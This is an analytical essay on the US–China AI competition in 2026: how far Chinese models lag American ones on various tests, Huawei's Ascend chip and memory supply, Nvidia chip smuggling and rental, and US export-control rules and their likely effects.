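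DeepSeek regained the lead among Chinese developers with V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two. The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched or nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics and science tests. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hard cybersecurity problems, the scores were 32% and 71%.

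CAISI combined the results into a single scale on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro about 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Readers might suspect bias because CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a standard science test.

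Less is certain about V4's hardware. Tao reported that vLLM Ascend, an open-source software project, supports V4 Pro on several versions of Huawei's Ascend hardware. That is progress, because Allen's industry sources had said in early 2025 that DeepSeek thought Ascend chips and their software were years from being a viable alternative. However, this support is only for running a finished model, and training is much more demanding. DeepSeek had found Ascend chips unattractive for training, while rating the 910C at roughly 60% of an H100 for running models. CAISI tested V4 Pro on Nvidia chips, but that isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

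By October 2026 Moonshot was ahead of DeepSeek again. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model had outscored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

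Most recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States, since the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later, on 3 December 2026, because the count rises every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind.

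Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its index of general ability.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, gave the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the lag in the title.
- *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones.

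The private tests are better evidence, because developers cannot tune their models to questions they haven't seen. A fair estimate of the American labs' lead is therefore between three and ten months, depending on the task, and the upper half of that range is more likely for unfamiliar work. These figures leave out models that the American labs have not released, so the true lead may be longer.

The evidence on whether the lead has grown since R1 is mixed. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models' lag had shrunk from between six and ten months in most of 2025 to between four and seven. *How far behind are open models?*, however, found that the gap was smallest around the time of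 R1. Nearly two years after R1, the evidence does not show the large and growing lead that both Allen and the Foundation for American Innovation expected.

### How a small gap in models can go with a large gap in chips

China still has far less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

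Even a severe shortage of chips might produce a lead of no more than Allen's "year or two", partly because AI is advancing so fast. A lag in months measures how long the follower takes to reach a point that the leader has passed, so faster progress shortens the lag for a given gap in computing power. In the estimates that Allen cited, computing resources grew 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms were worth another threefold, or 4.6 × 3 = 13.8-fold in total. At that pace, a lab with a seventh of its rival's computing power but equally good methods would be only about nine months behind, and a lab with a hundredth would be 21 months behind. These are rough calculations, and national totals are not the same as what one lab uses to train one model. Slower progress would lengthen the lead. If computing power stopped growing and only algorithms improved, the lab with a seventh of the computing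 power would be nearly two years behind.

A follower can also get by with less computing power, because it can read the leader's papers, distil its models and skip the experiments that failed. A country with few chips can still give a large share of them to one or two good labs, and people then judge the country by those labs' best model.

The shortage is more likely to affect how many people can use the model. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, much as DeepSeek had done after R1. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) described how publishing the weights helps, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, including chips that Moonshot could not legally buy.

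## Has China obtained the memory and AI chips it needs?

China has obtained many more AI chips than the US intended, but far too few to match American companies. Some are Huawei's Ascends, and most of the rest are Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, rent abroad or smuggle. Even the Ascends relied heavily on foreign parts until 2026, because Huawei had stockpiled Taiwanese dies and Korean memory before the US cut off each supply.

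### What Huawei had stockpiled by early 2025

Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS describes what unnamed government and industry sources told the institute about Huawei's chip supplies. Government officials said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend logic dies for Huawei's shell companies, and that Huawei now had all of them. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for a million chips. About a quarter of 910Cs failed when Huawei's partners joined the dies and memory in one package, which left roughly 750,000 working chips.

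Industry sources said that Huawei also had at least a year's supply of HBM. It had bought most of this from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, before the December 2024 limits took effect. Allen wrote that Washington had in effect chosen "attacking without the surprise", since plans for the limits had leaked months earlier.

Allen's third finding was that SMIC had enough Dutch lithography equipment for 85,000 advanced wafers a month but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Two smaller chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, could buy those tools legally because the controls depended on the buyer and the use. They told American suppliers that they would make only simple chips and denied any link to Huawei. According to Allen's sources, SMIC then acquired the tools it wanted from these two companies and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan, in a transfer completed in early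 2025.

Outside evidence supports the first two findings. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Only Allen's sources support the claim about the machine transfer.

### What 50,000 wafers a month would have meant

The same sources said that SMIC expected to produce 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Allen worked out what would follow if SMIC used them all for Ascends. About 80 dies fit on a wafer, and about 20% of them worked fully:

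- 50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% = 800,000 good dies a month
- 800,000 ÷ 2 dies per chip = 400,000 chips
- 400,000 × 75% surviving packaging = 300,000 chips

Allen estimated 400,000 chips a month and noted that packaging would reduce the number further. Even 300,000 a month would be 3.6 million a year. His estimate assumed a 20% yield, the figure his sources insisted on. The Financial Times had reported 40%, which would double the result, but Allen suggested that the newspaper's figure might include partly working chips.

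Allen didn't expect SMIC to devote all its capacity to Ascends, because Huawei also needs advanced chips for phones and other products. SMIC probably also missed the wafer target, given Nikkei's report that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, less than half the hypothetical total.

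Huawei has made its dies smaller, which lets it get more working chips from each wafer. The 910C's two dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, while those of its successor, the Ascend 950, measure only about 400. More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and each is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 20% working dies at the larger size would yield about 38% at the smaller one.

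### Where the memory for 2026 came from

Epoch AI thinks that memory, not logic, limits Huawei's output. Its median estimate divides the 1.5 million chips as follows:

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
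| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The ban's clearest effect is in the first row. Half of Huawei's chips this year have no HBM, and the 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Generating the answer requires the chip to read the model's weights repeatedly, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT. Only 750,000 of this year's chips have HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei's total output in 2025, before the 950PR went into mass production.

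The delay let Chinese firms stockpile HBM before the limits took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they gathered 13 million stacks and that 80% went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used enough of them to make about 300,000 older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, and the remainder would supply another 280,000 910Cs, for a total of nearly 1.2 million chips. The other 150,000 chips in the second row depend on HBM smuggled in 2025, which let Huawei save some of its stockpile. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products, and calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

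Allen objected to two exceptions, and CXMT's absence from the Entity List appears to have mattered much more than XMC's permission to keep buying machines. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei, while CXMT sells Huawei three quarters of its output. On those assumptions, XMC's memory goes into fewer than 30,000 of the 240,000 chips. Listing CXMT in 2024 would not necessarily have prevented the other chips from being made, because CXMT already had much of the equipment.

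Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million and at most 6% across Epoch AI's range. Nvidia's total comes from 5.9 million much more powerful chips. Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's total. These figures probably overstate Huawei's position, because its software makes poorer use of the hardware. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help.

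### Can Chinese memory replace the stockpile?

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on CXMT's production and on smuggling.

CXMT has advanced quickly since its first HBM2 but is not yet making good HBM in large quantities. By October 2026 it was about to start limited production of HBM3E, three generations after HBM2, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which is based on Reuters' unnamed sources. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The sources also said that Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory to raise output, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% the month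 before.

SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which uses these forecasts, expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026.

But Huawei's logic chips would still limit its computing power. Epoch AI expects that SMIC, without EUV lithography, will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, while Nvidia moves to much denser processes at TSMC. Nvidia's chips already deliver 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and that ratio could reach 9 in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that, if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

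These forecasts depend on many assumptions, and China could exceed them. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case where Chinese memory production expands greatly. That would be a huge increase, but still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long been the best-known critic of the controls. He argues, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), that tighter controls would only hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Imran Khalid (2026) thought China's self-reliance was already being hastened, and cited an analysis that found Chinese chip-equipment makers far more mature than had seemed plausible a few years earlier.

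Wessner (2026), from Allen's own institute, made a milder version of this argument in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. Wessner argued that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wanted targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation. Allen had similarly written in March 2025 that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

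Allen answered the critics more fully in his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025). He separated the claim that revenue from China pays for American research from the claim that bans push China to invest in competitors.

He answered the second claim by noting that Chinese companies became formidable in solar cells and electric vehicles, although the US had not restricted exports in either industry. He also cited Bernstein Research's review of China's chip industry, which in his reading showed that progress in each segment depended on the complexity of its technology and market, not on how tightly the US controlled it. On revenue, he argued that controls mostly shift demand for chipmaking machines rather than eliminate it. Because the world still needs the chips, he reasoned, factories in Taiwan or the United States will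 buy the advanced machines that China can't.

The solar and car examples show that China can build a strong industry without American controls to provoke it, but not that such provocation has no effect. Allen conceded that US penalties on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 had greatly strengthened Chinese leaders' determination to become self-reliant. The following year, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology. Allen stressed that no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. But YMTC acted because it feared future controls, so the example supports the critics at least as well as it supports him.

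Allen argues more convincingly that China may want to replace foreign machines without being able to. The controls also make replacing them harder, because Chinese equipment makers can no longer legally buy American parts or expertise.

Allen then asked the senators to imagine that the US sold nuclear submarines freely to China. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The comparison works well for chipmaking machines, which Chinese companies do take apart and copy. It is less convincing for AI chips, because much of Nvidia's hold on its customers comes from software. Labs have much more reason to help Huawei fix its programming tools if they can't buy Nvidia chips. Epoch AI describes how this help could improve Huawei's software, but thinks this has barely begun, because Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

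The critics are probably right that the controls encourage China's chip industry to develop. But few Ascend chips use Chinese HBM, which suggests that this development has so far made up for little of what China lost to the controls. Selling American chips to China probably wouldn't keep it dependent on them either, because Beijing is trying to do without them.

### Buying and renting Nvidia chips

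The US has tightened and then loosened its limits on legal chip sales to China. In April 2025 Donald Trump's administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, and in July it said that it would allow them again. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must have the chips tested in the US and show that American customers have enough supply. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the computing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. That limit is generous, since a seller that used all of it would send China a third of the combined total.

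Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates, so it could not simply buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported that the concern was Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could legally own the chips and rent them to a Chinese lab over the internet. Parekh (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, described giant Malaysian data centres as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

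### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

In December 2024, Allen suspected that smuggling explained some of Nvidia's rapidly growing revenue from Singapore. He noted in a later CSIS report that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's billing in its latest financial year but only 2% of its shipments. Most of the chips billed there went somewhere else, and the revenue figure doesn't show where. Companies may have ordinary reasons to pay from an office in Singapore, but the authorities there had recently arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China.

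Later estimates are much larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to a million H100s. Smugglers and other intermediaries would then have brought in more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

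The public evidence supports a smaller number. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, or about 220,000 chips if a server with eight chips costs $400,000. The rest of their estimate depends on private data, which SemiAnalysis sells. China also reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, but that alone proves little, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers.

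The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation on suspicion of supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. The number of chips diverted, if any, is unknown. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months before adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

Huang also lost his job over the affair, at least for a time. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called him Nvidia's former chief executive, and Rhodium Group wrote on 2 December that he had resigned. Two days later, Nanos and colleagues wrote that he was back.

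### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November BIS filed a rule against the rental of chips to Chinese companies. The announcement from BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS normally writes such rules itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

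- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying American company.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

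The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also say that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

### How large could the gap become?

Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms under two policies. The looser one would let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The stricter one would crack down on rental and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

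| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks that a muddle between the two is most likely, partly because Trump will worry about Chinese retaliation.

Suppose Huang's objection is entirely right, and strict controls make Chinese production succeed while loose ones keep it weak. On these estimates, the US would then have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls would have given it a much larger lead in 2027. That earlier lead could be decisive if AI systems soon begin to build their own successors. If progress is more gradual, the years after 2030 matter more, and by then a China with its own strong chip industry would have much less to fear from American controls.
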